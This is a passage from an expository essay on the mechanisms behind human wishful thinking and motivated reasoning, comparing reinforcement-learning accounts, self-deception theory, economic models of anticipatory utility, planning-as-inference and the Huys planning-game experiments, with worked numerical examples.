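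Byrnes answered in a comment, which Alexander reprinted in a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. He thinks different signals train people's responses to the lion and the letter. The inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps recognise objects and, in his view, helps control where people look, seems to get its own reward signal. That signal is high when something scary or exciting happens, so noticing a lion is very rewarding for this region. The decision to open an email comes from higher-level regions, which learn from the main signal of whether life is going well. This would explain why people look at lions but avoid their inboxes, without assuming that beliefs run on trainable circuits. He presented this as his current understanding, and other commenters disputed parts of it.

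### Would reward really teach anyone to miss a lion?

A commenter called Fox objected to the premise that Byrnes and Alexander share. Alexander describes reward learning as doing less of whatever led to a worse state than expected. Fox replied that a reinforcement learner compares an action with the alternatives in the same situation. When a lion is present, seeing it is unpleasant, but failing to see it is far worse. Reward could therefore, in principle, train a visual cortex to recognise lions.

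The learner doesn't know for certain what situation it is in, but the theory covers that too. It can use a belief state $b$, which gives a probability $b(s)$ to each state $s$ the world might be in, and choose the action with the best average:

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a)$$

As Fox pointed out, this works only if the probabilities follow Bayes' rule, which means weighing the evidence accurately. Suppose the blob has a 5% chance of being a lion. The learner loses 1 unit of reward by leaving. By staying, it loses 100 if the blob is a lion and nothing otherwise, which averages 5, so leaving is better. If a wish shrinks the 5% to 0.5%, the learner expects to lose only 0.5 by staying. It stays, and over many such blobs it loses an average of 4 more per blob than if it had left. The wish makes it feel safer but leaves it with less reward, so a learner that tries to maximise reward has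 good reason to keep its beliefs accurate.

This is a strong argument about what an ideal learner would end up doing, but an actual learner has to get there by correcting errors, and its critic calculates value from whatever state the rest of the brain passes to it. If Ned's visual system doesn't signal that a spider is there, his critic values the morning as a calm one, and nothing corrects it until the spider bites. Fox's learner needs either an accurate belief system that reward doesn't train, as Demski proposed, or consequences that arrive soon and often enough to penalize it each time it misses a threat.

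Another commenter, KJZ, who has a machine learning background, explained wishful thinking entirely by how quickly consequences follow, an idea similar to Byrnes's contrast between umbrellas and politics. KJZ suspects that people get difficult policies right only because the mental habits involved are useful for other things.

### The letter, with numbers

Fox thinks people leave tax letters unopened because they dislike them so much that the pain of opening one outweighs what they expect to gain. On this view, errors about what is in the letter are ordinary bad estimates.

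Suppose there is a 30% chance that the envelope holds a bill for 5. If she opens it and finds a bill, she pays the 5 and also feels distress now, equivalent to losing 1. If she ignores a bill, she later loses 20 in all, including penalties. If the letter isn't a bill, she loses nothing either way.

| | Average cost of opening | Average cost of ignoring |
|---|---|---|
| Later costs count in full | 0.3 × (1 + 5) = 1.8 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
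| Later costs count for one-fiftieth | 0.3 × (1 + 0.1) = 0.33 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

An ideal learner that cares about the future opens the letter, but a very short-sighted one puts it in the drawer, even though the 30% is accurate and the arithmetic is correct. One-fiftieth is an extreme weight, but a discount factor of 0.9 per step reaches it after about 37 steps. If the steps are days, most penalties arrive later than that. With these costs, the learner stops opening the letter once the weight falls below one-fifteenth.

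The 30% multiplies every cost in the table, so it has no effect on the choice. A woman who was 90% sure of a bill would leave the letter shut for the same reason. The calculation therefore explains avoidance but not belief. For wishful thinking, something must also lower her probability slightly, while the letter stays unopened and so doesn't correct it. In Byrnes's account, the leaflet theory comes back to her mind because it is more appealing, while in Alexander's, reward lowers the probability itself.

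One commenter suggested that evolution protected people from this kind of avoidance with an ugly hack, by making "there might be a lion" scarier than "there is a lion", so that checking brings relief whatever the answer. In the short-sighted case, opening the letter becomes the better choice if worry subtracts more than 0.21 from the value of leaving it shut. This fits Byrnes's view that anxiety partly corrects a search that would otherwise skip bad news.

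Gabriel, a commenter who has trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments, endorsed Fox's comment and suggested that a thought's salience is the probability that it is right times the value gained if it is. Suppose the woman thinks a refund is 5% likely and values it at 10, while a leaflet is 65% likely and worth 0.5 in relief. The refund scores 0.5 and the leaflet about 0.33, so she thinks more about the refund while still considering it very unlikely. She would be thinking wishfully only if she judged the refund more likely because it came to mind often. Gabriel says the value usually outweighs the probability in abstract matters, where people get little feedback about probabilities.

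### The investor who never sells

Several commenters told Alexander that the eventual harm from missing a lion keeps vision accurate. He replied with the example of an investor who buys Bitcoin, checks the price every day and plans not to sell before retirement. A green arrow pointing up makes him feel rich, and a red arrow pointing down makes him feel stupid. He dies at 64, before selling, so he never learns from a final outcome whether he read the arrows correctly. The arrows act as small rewards and punishments, yet he never starts to see red arrows as green. Alexander concluded that final consequences can't be what keeps the investor's vision accurate.

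He added that reward learning isn't this reliable even where it clearly operates. The long-term reward of good health should stop a dieter from eating brownies but often doesn't, whereas people see lions as lions every time.

The investor is a good counterexample to the claim that each perception stays accurate because of its own consequences. Reward could still have trained his vision on other occasions, when misreading a red light or an unripe fruit did matter, as Alexander concedes. A brain can't easily change how it sees the colour of one arrow without damaging its sight in general. The case therefore leaves open whether reward trains vision, but it shows that reward can't change a belief on its own when that belief depends on machinery with many other uses. A belief such as "the price will recover by spring" depends on much less. The investor can hold it or drop it without harming his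 eyesight, and no arrow on the screen today will show that he is wrong.

Alexander also offered an example from his own life as evidence against perfect Bayesian brains. While on a diet, he visited friends who sometimes leave brownies on their kitchen counter. He tried not to look, but part of him didn't want to miss out, so in a split second he compromised by glancing at the edge of the counter while keeping the most likely spot out of view. Two wishes shared control of his eyes, but this doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because Byrnes expects wishes to steer the eyes too, and Alexander's belief about the brownies never changed.

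### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

Explaining how the brain produces a bias doesn't explain why natural selection didn't eliminate it. Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, suggested an answer in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If others are good at spotting lies, a liar does better when he doesn't know he is lying, because he shows no signs of nervousness. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed the full theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, adding that self-deception saves the mental effort of conscious lying. A man selling a car with a rattling gearbox will sound more convincing if he believes the rattle is harmless, and he won't have to watch his words.

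The most direct tests look at whether people become more confident when they have someone to convince. In *Deception and self-deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave a demanding intelligence test to 688 people across two experiments. They then told some participants that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Before anyone tried to persuade others, each participant privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a small group.

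The experimenters paid participants for accuracy. In the standard version of their method, the computer draws a random percentage. If it is higher than the chance the participant stated, she gets a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning a prize. Otherwise she wins the prize only if she really is in the top two. Someone with a true chance of 50% who states 70% will sometimes miss out on a 60% ticket and bet on herself at 50% instead. If every percentage is equally likely, overstating by 20 points lowers her chance of the prize only slightly, from 62.5% to 60.5%.

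In a 2016 draft that covered one experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele reported that the would-be persuaders were 50% more overconfident than the control group and responded less to objective feedback about their performance. Because the feedback was partly random, some people gained more confidence than others by luck, and those people were more persuasive face to face. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that participants overestimated their performance more often when they expected to persuade someone, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news.

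*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (2014) studied the question outside the laboratory. Observers overrated people who overrated themselves and underrated people who underrated themselves. The pattern fits Trivers's theory, but it is only a correlation. A fluent speaker, for example, may impress both himself and others without deceiving himself.

The two sets of experiments are better evidence because they assigned people at random to persuade others. They show that the prospect of persuading others can inflate a person's private confidence, and that the extra confidence pays. They can't show that people have the bias because it helps them persuade, since wanting the money could cause wishful thinking just as any other desire could. In Byrnes's terms, "I did well" became a more appealing thought for people who were about to say it for money, so they kept it and looked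 for support. His account would predict the biased search that Soldà and colleagues found.

A reader offered Alexander Trivers's theory as the conventional explanation. Alexander replied that it explains why people deceive themselves but not how, just as "to spot predators" explains why animals see but not how the eye works. He thinks a theory should lose credit for every piece of information it requires genes to pass to the brain. Humans have about 20,000 genes, most of which do unrelated things such as setting the flexibility of a kidney cell's membrane, and a mutation can't simply make people believe whatever helps them persuade others. Reward learning already exists, so if it produces self-deception as a side effect, no new mechanism has to evolve.

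### Two planners in one head

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* raises a more basic objection to the persuasion theory, that people deceive themselves even when nobody else is involved. For example, a man who has been playing the strategy game Civilization all evening knows at 10 pm that he should get ready for bed, but he tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour can't matter much. Self-deception can also make a person less persuasive. After a mistake, people instinctively explain why they did nothing wrong, though an apology would often serve them better.

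The essay's author allows that the persuasion theory fits some cases. For example, a man who left his partner waiting for two hours because he was enjoying a conversation will defend himself better if he has convinced himself that it wasn't so bad. A commenter also defended the theory in the case of apologies, arguing that getting others to go along with an obvious untruth is a show of power. This argument may apply more to a politician's denials than to a husband's.

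The essay's explanation uses two planners instead of persuasion. One is old and short-sighted, and looks for whatever will bring good feelings soon. The other can plan for the distant future, cares about reputation and other people's reactions, and evolved recently, perhaps only in humans. At 10 pm the long-range planner calls for going to bed. The short-sighted planner tries out signals to the rest of the brain until one keeps the good feelings coming, as it has always done. Some of those signals now go to the long-range planner. "It's not that bad if I go to bed late" happens to satisfy it, so the game continues. The short-sighted planner isn't trying to deceive and would treat any other obstacle the same way.

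On this view, motivated reasoning was harmful even in prehistory, and evolution hasn't had time to remove it. The author gives several reasons to expect human brains to have flaws that evolution hasn't yet fixed. People are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could have built a civilisation, since smarter ancestors would have done it sooner. Human brains were also still changing quickly in recent evolutionary time. The author accepts that if other mammals also showed motivated reasoning, the trait would be old, which would be much better evidence that it is useful.

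The two-planner account explains excuses for staying up better than it explains hope. One commenter pointed to gamblers who believe that their next lottery ticket will pay off on average, and to competitors who overrate their chances of winning. Neither belief seems to bring any immediate reward, unless holding it is itself pleasant. If it is, the pleasure explains the belief and the second planner isn't needed.

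### No cheap repair

Byrnes replied to the essay by comparing motivated reasoning to humans' inability to fly. Nobody needs to explain why humans still can't fly, because that is the default and no small genetic change would give them wings. In his view, motivated reasoning comes with the search for appealing thoughts, which other mammals share, so evolution could remove it only by finding another way of planning that worked as well, if one exists. He also questioned the assumption that motivated reasoning is recent, since nobody knows whether dogs or mice ever reason this way.

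His reply doesn't explain why a search guided by appeal would miss a widget's faults. If finding them early would save the designer a lot of money, a perfect critic would assign a high value to the thought of looking for them, and the designer's search would lead to them. Searching by appeal goes wrong only where the critic's valuations are wrong or too short-sighted.

In a comment on the same essay, Seth Herd agrees with Byrnes and adds that the critic can use all of a person's intelligence to guess how good a thought, plan or belief is, but the person seldom finds out when a guess is wrong. He sees two ways to find out. Someone the person respects may say at once that an idea is stupid, or the person may get feedback much later and trace it back to the idea that caused the trouble. Tracing it back is laborious and may lead to ideas the person doesn't want to question. Both kinds of correction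 are rare on hard questions, so many bad guesses survive.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the critic gives two thoughts a value of +5 when the right value is 0, and each correction removes a tenth of the remaining error. The first thought is "I needn't check for my umbrella", which experience corrects every day in a rainy month. After 30 corrections its value is down to 0.2. The second is a flattering political opinion, which events correct once a year. After five years its value is still nearly 3, and the person has been enjoying it and collecting arguments for it all that time.

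Herd's point also narrows the gap between Byrnes and Fox. Fox's learner opens the letter because its values are right, while Byrnes's woman leaves it shut because hers are wrong, but with quick and frequent correction the two would behave alike. Byrnes and Fox still disagree with Alexander about whether reward ever changes beliefs other than by affecting what the person looks at or thinks about.

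### Where the predictions differ

Several of these explanations can be true together, because a theory that wishful thinking evolved to help people persuade others is compatible with a theory of the mechanism that produces it. But each explanation makes a prediction that the others don't require.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Partly trainable beliefs (Alexander) | Beliefs lean towards the welcome answer even after a person has considered all the evidence with equal care |
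| Short-sighted avoidance (Fox) | People avoid bad news while judging its likelihood as well as they judge anything else, and an immediate charge for delay ends the avoidance |
| Self-deception for persuasion (von Hippel and Trivers) | The bias is strongest about matters on which people commonly had to convince others, and weak where no one would ever care |
| Two planners | The bias favours comfort in the near future, and animals without long-range planning don't have it |
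| Search for appealing thoughts (Byrnes) | Any animal that plans by such a search has the bias, with or without an audience or a second planner |
| Rare correction (Herd) | The same person is clear-headed where feedback is quick and biased where it is slow, even if she cares equally about both |

The persuasion experiments bear on only one row, and they support it only in part. An audience made people more biased, but the theory also requires the bias to be weak where there has never been an audience. The example of the Civilization player suggests that it isn't.

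The test on animals would separate Byrnes's explanation from the two planners, but it is hard to run. A researcher could teach a mouse that a high tone means sugar water at one lever and a low tone means a shock that it can prevent at another, and then play a tone halfway between. If a thirsty mouse presses the sugar lever more often than one that has just drunk, it may have heard the tone as higher because it wanted the drink. Or it may have heard the tone correctly, been unsure what it meant, and decided that a drink was worth the risk of a shock. Only the first would be wishful thinking, because it involves a changed belief, but the lever presses alone don't show which happened.

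## Beliefs held for comfort, and plans computed as predictions

Economists who write about wishful thinking mostly start from the enjoyment people get from looking forward to something, such as a holiday. They ask which beliefs would suit a person best and leave open how the brain arrives at them, so their models contain no search through candidate thoughts. A separate line of work in AI and neuroscience treats planning as a kind of prediction. It shares a formula with the economic models and also contains no such search, but the two have little else in common.

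### Pleasant expectations and worse decisions

If people cared only about what happens to them, accurate beliefs would always serve them best. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) assumes that people also enjoy or dread what they expect, so an optimist is happier today than a realist with the same prospects. But the optimist also acts on her beliefs, and if she expects to be rich, she saves too little. In this model, the best beliefs are the ones that give her the highest average happiness over her whole life, when events occur with their true probabilities.

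A little optimism is nearly always beneficial. Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of a tax bill, and each percentage point by which she underestimates that chance reduces her dread by 0.1 (the numbers are invented). Her optimism also makes her put aside too little money, but the loss from this grows with the square of her error, so a slightly wrong belief does almost no harm.

| Her belief in a bill | Dread saved | Loss from saving too little | Net gain |
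|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

She does best at 40%, or at 49% if mistakes do ten times as much harm, so Brunnermeier and Parker expect people to become more realistic as errors become more harmful. In one of their cases, a worker can swap an uncertain income for a fair fixed one. If the income is only slightly risky, she is better off being optimistic and refusing the swap, but if it is very risky, she is better off with sober beliefs that lead her to accept. In that case, she starts out less happy than a worker who was never offered the swap.

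People in this model are optimistic about their own bets rather than about the world in general. In one worked example, an asset has a 75% chance of doing well. About 78% of the traders put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the rest put it at 38% and bet against it. Every trader is optimistic about her own position, and none believes the true figure. This optimism has limits. For example, a woman with a lottery ticket can believe that her number will come up, but without a ticket she can't believe that she will win.

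One difficulty is that something must know the true probabilities to choose the best false ones. Brunnermeier and Parker assign this choice to hardwired, subconscious processes, and in their model it happens once, before life begins. Afterwards the person reasons correctly from false starting beliefs without knowing they are false. In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) suggest one way to make sense of this, which is to imagine parents choosing beliefs for their children.

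### Paying for distance from the evidence

Caplin and Leahy keep the pleasure of anticipation but replace the cost. Their wishful thinker doesn't consider the decisions she will get wrong. What holds her back is that a belief becomes harder to sustain the further it lies from the evidence. Let $p(\omega)$ be the probability that an unbiased expert would give to outcome $\omega$, $q(\omega)$ the probability that she gives it, and $u(\omega)$ how good it would be for her. She holds the beliefs that maximise

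$$\sum_\omega q(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;-\; \frac{1}{\theta}\sum_\omega q(\omega)\ln\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)}$$

The first sum is the pleasure of anticipation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. $\theta$ sets how easily she can distort her beliefs, and at $\theta = 0$ she can't distort them at all.

At the best $q$, she can't gain by moving a sliver of belief from one outcome to another. A little more belief in $\omega$ brings $u(\omega)$ in pleasure and costs $\frac{1}{\theta}\left(\ln\frac{q(\omega)}{p(\omega)} + 1\right)$, so the difference between the two must be the same for every outcome. Rearranging gives

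$$q(\omega) \propto p(\omega)\, e^{\theta u(\omega)}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that she then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a bill and a leaflet are equally likely, with a leaflet worth 1 and a bill worth 0. Her belief in the leaflet is $e/(e+1)$, or 73%, at $\theta = 1$ and 88% at $\theta = 2$. At $\theta = 1$, raising her belief from 50% to 73% adds 0.23 of pleasure and incurs a penalty of 0.11, for a net gain of 0.12. Raising it to 80% would add 0.30 of pleasure in total but incur a penalty of 0.19, for a slightly smaller net gain of 0.11.

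The wish multiplies her odds as a piece of evidence would. At $\theta = 2$ the factor is $e^2$, about 7.4, which is close to the 8 to 1 that the widget designer reached by overlooking bad news. Someone who saw only the final beliefs could hardly tell his case from hers. Caplin and Leahy don't model the process, but they mention selective memory and selective attention as ways it might happen. Augias and Barreto, who use the same formula, add avoiding free information and inventing elaborate stories to justify oneself. If $\theta$ stands for processes like these, the formula may describe roughly what a mechanism like Byrnes's produces.

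Caplin and Leahy stress that wishful thinking is not magical thinking. With $\theta = 1$ and the same payoffs, a person believes a 1% chance of the good outcome is 2.7%, and a 99% chance is 99.6%. The bias is largest when the good outcome is somewhat less likely than the bad one. A 38% chance then seems like 62%, so the person wrongly believes the good outcome is the more likely one.

The formula also explains why people put things off. Caplin and Leahy describe a chore with a disutility of 1 if done today. If left until later, its disutility is 0.5 if the person turns out to be free and 2 if she turns out to be busy, with equal odds. The average is 1.25, so she should do it now. At $\theta = 1$, she thinks she has an 82% chance of being free, which lowers the disutility she expects from waiting to 0.77. Adding the 0.22 penalty for distorting her belief brings the total to 0.99, just under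 1, so she waits.

It even gives her a reason to leave the envelope sealed. If she opens it, she learns the truth, which is worth 0.5 on average in the example with the leaflet. Leaving it sealed lets her hold the 73% belief, which is worth 0.62 after the penalty for distorting it. She therefore prefers not to know unless the information would improve her decisions by more than 0.12. The short-sighted learner in Fox's comment also avoided the letter, but her estimate of the chance of a bill did not change. Here the avoidance and the false belief have the same cause. Brunnermeier and Parker's woman could be better off not knowing, but she takes her beliefs for the truth, so she sees no reason to protect them by leaving the envelope sealed.

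The two models disagree most sharply when the stakes are high. Consider a skydiver with a 1% chance that her parachute is badly packed, and let the resulting accident be worth −10. On the true odds, a check that removes the danger is worth 0.1. A wishful thinker with $\theta = 1$ values the danger at $\ln(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{-10})$, or about −0.01, so the check is worth only a tenth as much to her. If the accident is worth −1,000, the check is really worth 10, but it is still worth only 0.01 to her, because the worse the accident would be, the less likely she believes it is. Caplin and Leahy can explain why real skydivers check their parachutes by saying that $\theta$ is small where evidence is plentiful, but then the explanation depends entirely on $\theta$, which the formula offers no way to predict. They suggest adding a concern for future mistakes as a next step. Brunnermeier and Parker's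 model already includes that concern, and their skydiver's beliefs would be close to realistic.

*Wishful Thinking Is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) shows that many other measures of distance also tilt beliefs towards better outcomes, some so strongly that a person can give an unwelcome outcome no chance at all. In *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2025), she can raise any probability without penalty up to a fixed multiple of its original value, but cannot raise it further. If the multiple is two, a woman facing even odds of a bill or a leaflet can become certain of the leaflet. The tilt towards good outcomes is therefore more dependable than figures such as 73%, which depend on the measure.

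None of this explains people who expect the worst. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent provide a formula for them in their work on decision-makers who distrust their own model of the world and guard against its being wrong. Their formula amounts to putting a minus sign in front of $\theta$, which turns the 73% into 27%. Caplin and Leahy think both patterns exist and leave the question of when each applies to future research.

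### Beliefs as a kind of reward

These models require beliefs to have value in themselves. In *The value of beliefs*, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot (2020) argue that the brain does value them this way. They propose that being certain and expecting good things, both of which people like, act as internal rewards.

Part of the evidence comes from animals that seek information they can't use. Monkeys, rats and pigeons look for cues that reveal early how big a coming reward will be, even after long experience has shown that they can't change it, and animals will give up some of the reward for these cues. In monkeys, midbrain dopamine neurons respond similarly to more water than predicted and to more information than predicted. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that tracks the value of different rewards, use separate codes for the water and for information about it. So the brain seems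 to compare water and information on a common scale when choosing, while still representing them separately.

This evidence shows that beliefs can affect reward, which Byrnes accepts, but not that reward affects beliefs. A monkey that gives up juice for an early cue has changed what it will see, but it still learns whatever the cue shows. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot also hold that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and that this asymmetry disappears in threatening surroundings, where it would be dangerous. If so, wishes affect how people interpret news as well as which news they look for.

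### A bet placed below awareness

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is wise even if God's existence is unlikely, because a believer gains so much if God exists and loses so little otherwise. Rigoli (2026) proposes in *Bayes or Pascal?* that the brain forms ordinary beliefs by unconsciously placing bets of this kind.

The brain first combines what it already expected with the new evidence to reach an accurate probability for each hypothesis. It then calculates the expected payoff of accepting each hypothesis, given that it might be true or false, and the hypothesis with the highest payoff becomes the person's conscious belief. In Rigoli's example, accepting that the climate is changing is worth 10 if it is and 2 if it isn't, so at a 20% probability the expected payoff is 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax is worth 2, the person believes in climate change, even though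 her brain gave it only a 20% probability. The head of an oil company would lose a lot of business by accepting climate change if it turned out to be false, so the same evidence may leave him believing it is a hoax.

The tax letter shows how abruptly such a belief can change. Suppose that accepting "leaflet" is worth 4 if she is right and −2 if a bill catches her unprepared, while accepting "bill" is worth 1 if she is right and −1 if she has worried for nothing. When the evidence makes a bill 60% likely, "leaflet" averages 0.4 and "bill" 0.2, so she believes the letter is a leaflet. At 70%, the averages are −0.2 and 0.4, so she believes it is a bill. Her belief switches at 62.5%, whereas under Caplin and Leahy's formula her confidence that it is a leaflet would fall gradually as a bill became more likely.

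Rigoli measures confidence as the gap between the best average and the next best, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Oddly, if every payoff were ten times larger, she would be ten times as confident on the same evidence.

Of the comfort models, Rigoli's is the closest to Byrnes's. An evidence-driven system produces hypotheses with probabilities based on the evidence, and a value-driven system picks the winner. Byrnes and Rigoli disagree about what the winner is. Byrnes would call it a thought that the woman keeps in mind, while her belief stays in the world-model at 60% for a bill. Rigoli defines a belief as the conscious acceptance of a hypothesis, so for him the winner is the belief and the 60% is only a step in forming it. Part of this disagreement is about the word "belief", but what she does with her money could help settle the rest. If she sincerely says "leaflet"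 and still sets aside enough for a bill, the 60% estimate is still affecting her behaviour.

### Planning by assuming success

An agent can also plan by prediction alone. It assumes that everything went as well as possible, then infers what must have happened. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is a tutorial on how to do this, and it covers algorithms, not people.

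The trick is to add an imaginary event to the world-model at each step, "this step was optimal". Its probability is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward at that step. (A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards have to be zero or less, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them achieves this without affecting the answer.) The planner then supposes that the event occurred at every step and applies Bayes' rule. For a whole course of events $\tau$, meaning a sequence of actions and their results, this gives

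$$p(\tau \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{\sum_t r_t}$$

With $\theta = 1$ and reward in place of utility, this is Caplin and Leahy's formula. They derived it by assuming that a person enjoys pleasant beliefs. Here the same tilt towards good outcomes comes from reasoning backwards from success, without that assumption.

Planning by assuming success and inferring the actions that led to it is harmless when the results of actions are certain. A driver who knows exactly how long each road takes can assume that she caught her flight, infer that she left at eight and took the bypass, and then do both. Only her actions are uncertain, so inferring them is the same as choosing them.

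This method goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Take a lottery ticket that wins once in 1,000 times, with a reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing. Winning gets a weight of $0.001 \times e^{10}$, about 22, and losing gets 0.999, so the planner infers a probability of 22 in 23, or about 96%, that the ticket won. The ticket's true average reward is 0.01, but the method values it at $\ln(22 + 0.999)$, or about 3.1, because the rare win gets far more weight than the loss. A planner using this value would buy the ticket at a price of 1.

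The 96% is the correct probability that the planner won, given that things went well. It becomes wishful thinking only when the planner treats it as the probability that it will win. The two are easy to confuse because the method infers the planner's future observations as well as its actions, as *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out. Levine attributes the problem to a hidden assumption that the planner has some control over how the world responds, although it is penalized for departing from the true odds.

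His fix is to let the calculation change which actions the planner takes, but require it to use the true probabilities for everything that follows from them. The ticket is then worth 0.01 again, and the chance of winning returns to one in 1,000. The same restriction has to cover the situation the planner starts from. Suppose an envelope has a 30% chance of holding a bill (reward −2) and otherwise holds a leaflet (reward 0). Without the restriction, a planner that assumes the evening went well will infer that the chance of a bill was only 5%, though nothing it does this evening can change what is already in the envelope.

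If human planning works anything like this, wishful thinking could arise when the restriction fails. The brain would reasonably assume success when choosing its own actions, but the assumption would also distort its beliefs about dice, other people and the contents of sealed envelopes. This could happen even if those beliefs brought no comfort. The explanation is conjecture, since Levine's tutorial shows only that such a planner could exist and how an engineer would keep the assumption from affecting other beliefs.

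### Preferences as predictions

Some neuroscientists think the brain works in a similar way. Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston developed with many colleagues, holds that people act to make their predictions come true. When someone reaches for a cup, their brain first predicts the sensation of the arm moving towards it. The arm is still at rest, so the actual sensation doesn't match the prediction, and reflexes remove the mismatch by moving the arm.

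Friston, Shiner and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference*, extend this to everything that people seem to want. They propose that the brain tries to avoid surprise, and that "rewards are just familiar sensory states". The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability that the brain gave it. If that probability is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the outcome's reward, the surprise is $-r$ plus a constant, so avoiding surprise and seeking reward lead to the same behaviour. Friston and colleagues think this avoids the circularity of the usual explanation, in which reward explains why animals seek certain things and the seeking shows that those things are rewards. In their account, dopamine sets how much confidence the brain places in a cue, and dopamine neurons only appear to report reward prediction errors. Their evidence is a set of simulations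 in which lowering the simulated dopamine produced trouble switching between movements, much like that seen in Parkinson's disease.

Byrnes holds that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want, which is a serious objection to the theory that wanting is a kind of expecting. A prisoner serving a life sentence wants to walk out of the gate but would be astonished if he did. The woman with the letter may fully expect a bill she doesn't want. If the theory were right, the prisoner should either be confident of release or not want it much.

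Friston and colleagues could answer that the brain makes predictions at many levels, with different degrees of confidence. The prisoner might predict freedom at one level and another night in his cell at another. But the prediction that he will be free would have to persist through thousands of nights that contradict it, while the prediction about his cell changes as soon as the guards move him. Two predictions that respond so differently to evidence look very much like a desire and a belief. Calling them both predictions would still leave the theory with the separation between desire and belief that Byrnes starts from.

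Active inference is a more convincing account of moving an arm than of opening a prison gate. Predicting that one's arm will move is enough to move it, so the prediction is also a correct plan, but predicting that the gate will open does not open it. The theory therefore has the same difficulty that arises in Levine's lottery, and it needs some way to distinguish outcomes that a prediction can bring about from those it can't.

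### Pleasure, access to evidence and control

The comfort models, the planning models and Byrnes's account can each explain why the woman mistakes her letter for a leaflet, but the size of her error depends on something different in each.

In the comfort models, the more pleasant a belief is, the larger the error. This should hold even if she has read every old letter from the tax office and examined the envelope closely, as long as some doubt remains. Byrnes also expects stronger wishes to lead to larger errors, but only because they make her skip more of the evidence. If she considers all of it with equal care, she should reach the same estimate as a stranger would. To test between the two accounts, a researcher would have to vary how much she wants the envelope to hold a leaflet while keeping the evidence she considers the same, and it is hard to control which evidence she considers.

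An experiment could instead keep the wish fixed and vary how easy the evidence is to avoid. If the evidence is a set of old letters, Byrnes expects a larger error when they are in a locked cabinet than when they are on the table, because the person can skip them without noticing. Caplin and Leahy expect no difference if $\theta$ is a fixed trait of the person. If they let $\theta$ rise whenever evidence is easy to avoid, their formula gives the same prediction as Byrnes's account and is no longer an alternative to it.

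A thought can also have positive valence without being pleasant. If the woman settles on "bill" because it fits her story of persecution, the belief isn't pleasant, so explaining it by comfort requires some hidden pleasure in being proved right. Byrnes only has to claim that the thought appeals to her. That claim is easier to make, perhaps too easy, since he can make it about almost any thought that a person keeps.

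If the fault lies in planning, her sense of what depends on her should matter more than the pleasure or the cabinet. Someone waiting for the result of a job interview had some influence over it and could easily go on planning for success after her part was over, while someone waiting for a coin to land had no influence over the result. With the same odds and the same prize, someone whose plans leak into her predictions should be more hopeful about the interview than about the coin. Someone who merely enjoys hoping should be equally hopeful about both, unless the coin leaves her less room to argue about the odds.

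## Does the brain choose its thoughts by predicted value?

Byrnes's account, unlike the comfort models, requires that brains sometimes drop a thought because it is unappealing. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from the moves people make in planning games, people's reports of what they thought about, and brain activity.

### Planning that stops at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers a planning game. Two keys moved the player between six boxes on a screen, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. Players knew where each key led and had two to eight moves to earn as much as they could. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, too many to check in one's head, so everyone had to skip some.

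The volunteers played in three groups with the same largest gain, 140, but with largest losses of 140, 100 and 70. In the first group, at least one of the best routes always avoided the largest loss, so a player who refused to think past it gave up nothing. In the other two, the best route sometimes went through the largest loss to reach a bigger gain.

Players tended to stop planning when they reached a large loss. From each player's choices, Huys and colleagues estimated the chance of stopping after a large loss and after any other move. For 40 of the 46 players, the chance was higher after a large loss, and it was no lower in the groups where this habit cost money. A model in which players considered every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices, while the best model with early stopping predicted 91%.

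An example with invented numbers shows how stopping early can lead to a worse choice. One route loses 70, gains 140 and loses 20, for a total of +50. Another loses 20, loses 20 and gains 20, for a total of −20. A player stops evaluating a route with probability 0.7 after a large loss and 0.2 after any other move, and ignores the moves after that. On average he values the better route at −70 + 0.3 × (140 − 0.8 × 20) = −32.8 and the worse one at −20 + 0.8 × (−20 + 0.8 × 20) = −23.2, so he picks the worse route and ends up with 70 less.

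Players weighed a large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, but even after allowing for this, Huys and colleagues needed the early stopping to explain the players' choices.

The result supports Byrnes only in part. People did seem to abandon a line of thought when it turned unpleasant, before reaching the gain that followed. But Byrnes's valence should reflect what a thought leads to, just as the thought of fetching a sweater includes getting warm. A well-trained critic would have learned that this loss came before a large gain. Huys and colleagues think the stopping is a reflex, triggered by the loss itself, whatever the final result.

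Learned value did influence players' choices elsewhere in the game, and it misled them. From one box, players could pay 20 to reach a second box that usually led to a large reward. When they had only one move left, they could not collect that reward, and the other key would have earned them 20. They still paid to go to the second box about 40% of the time.

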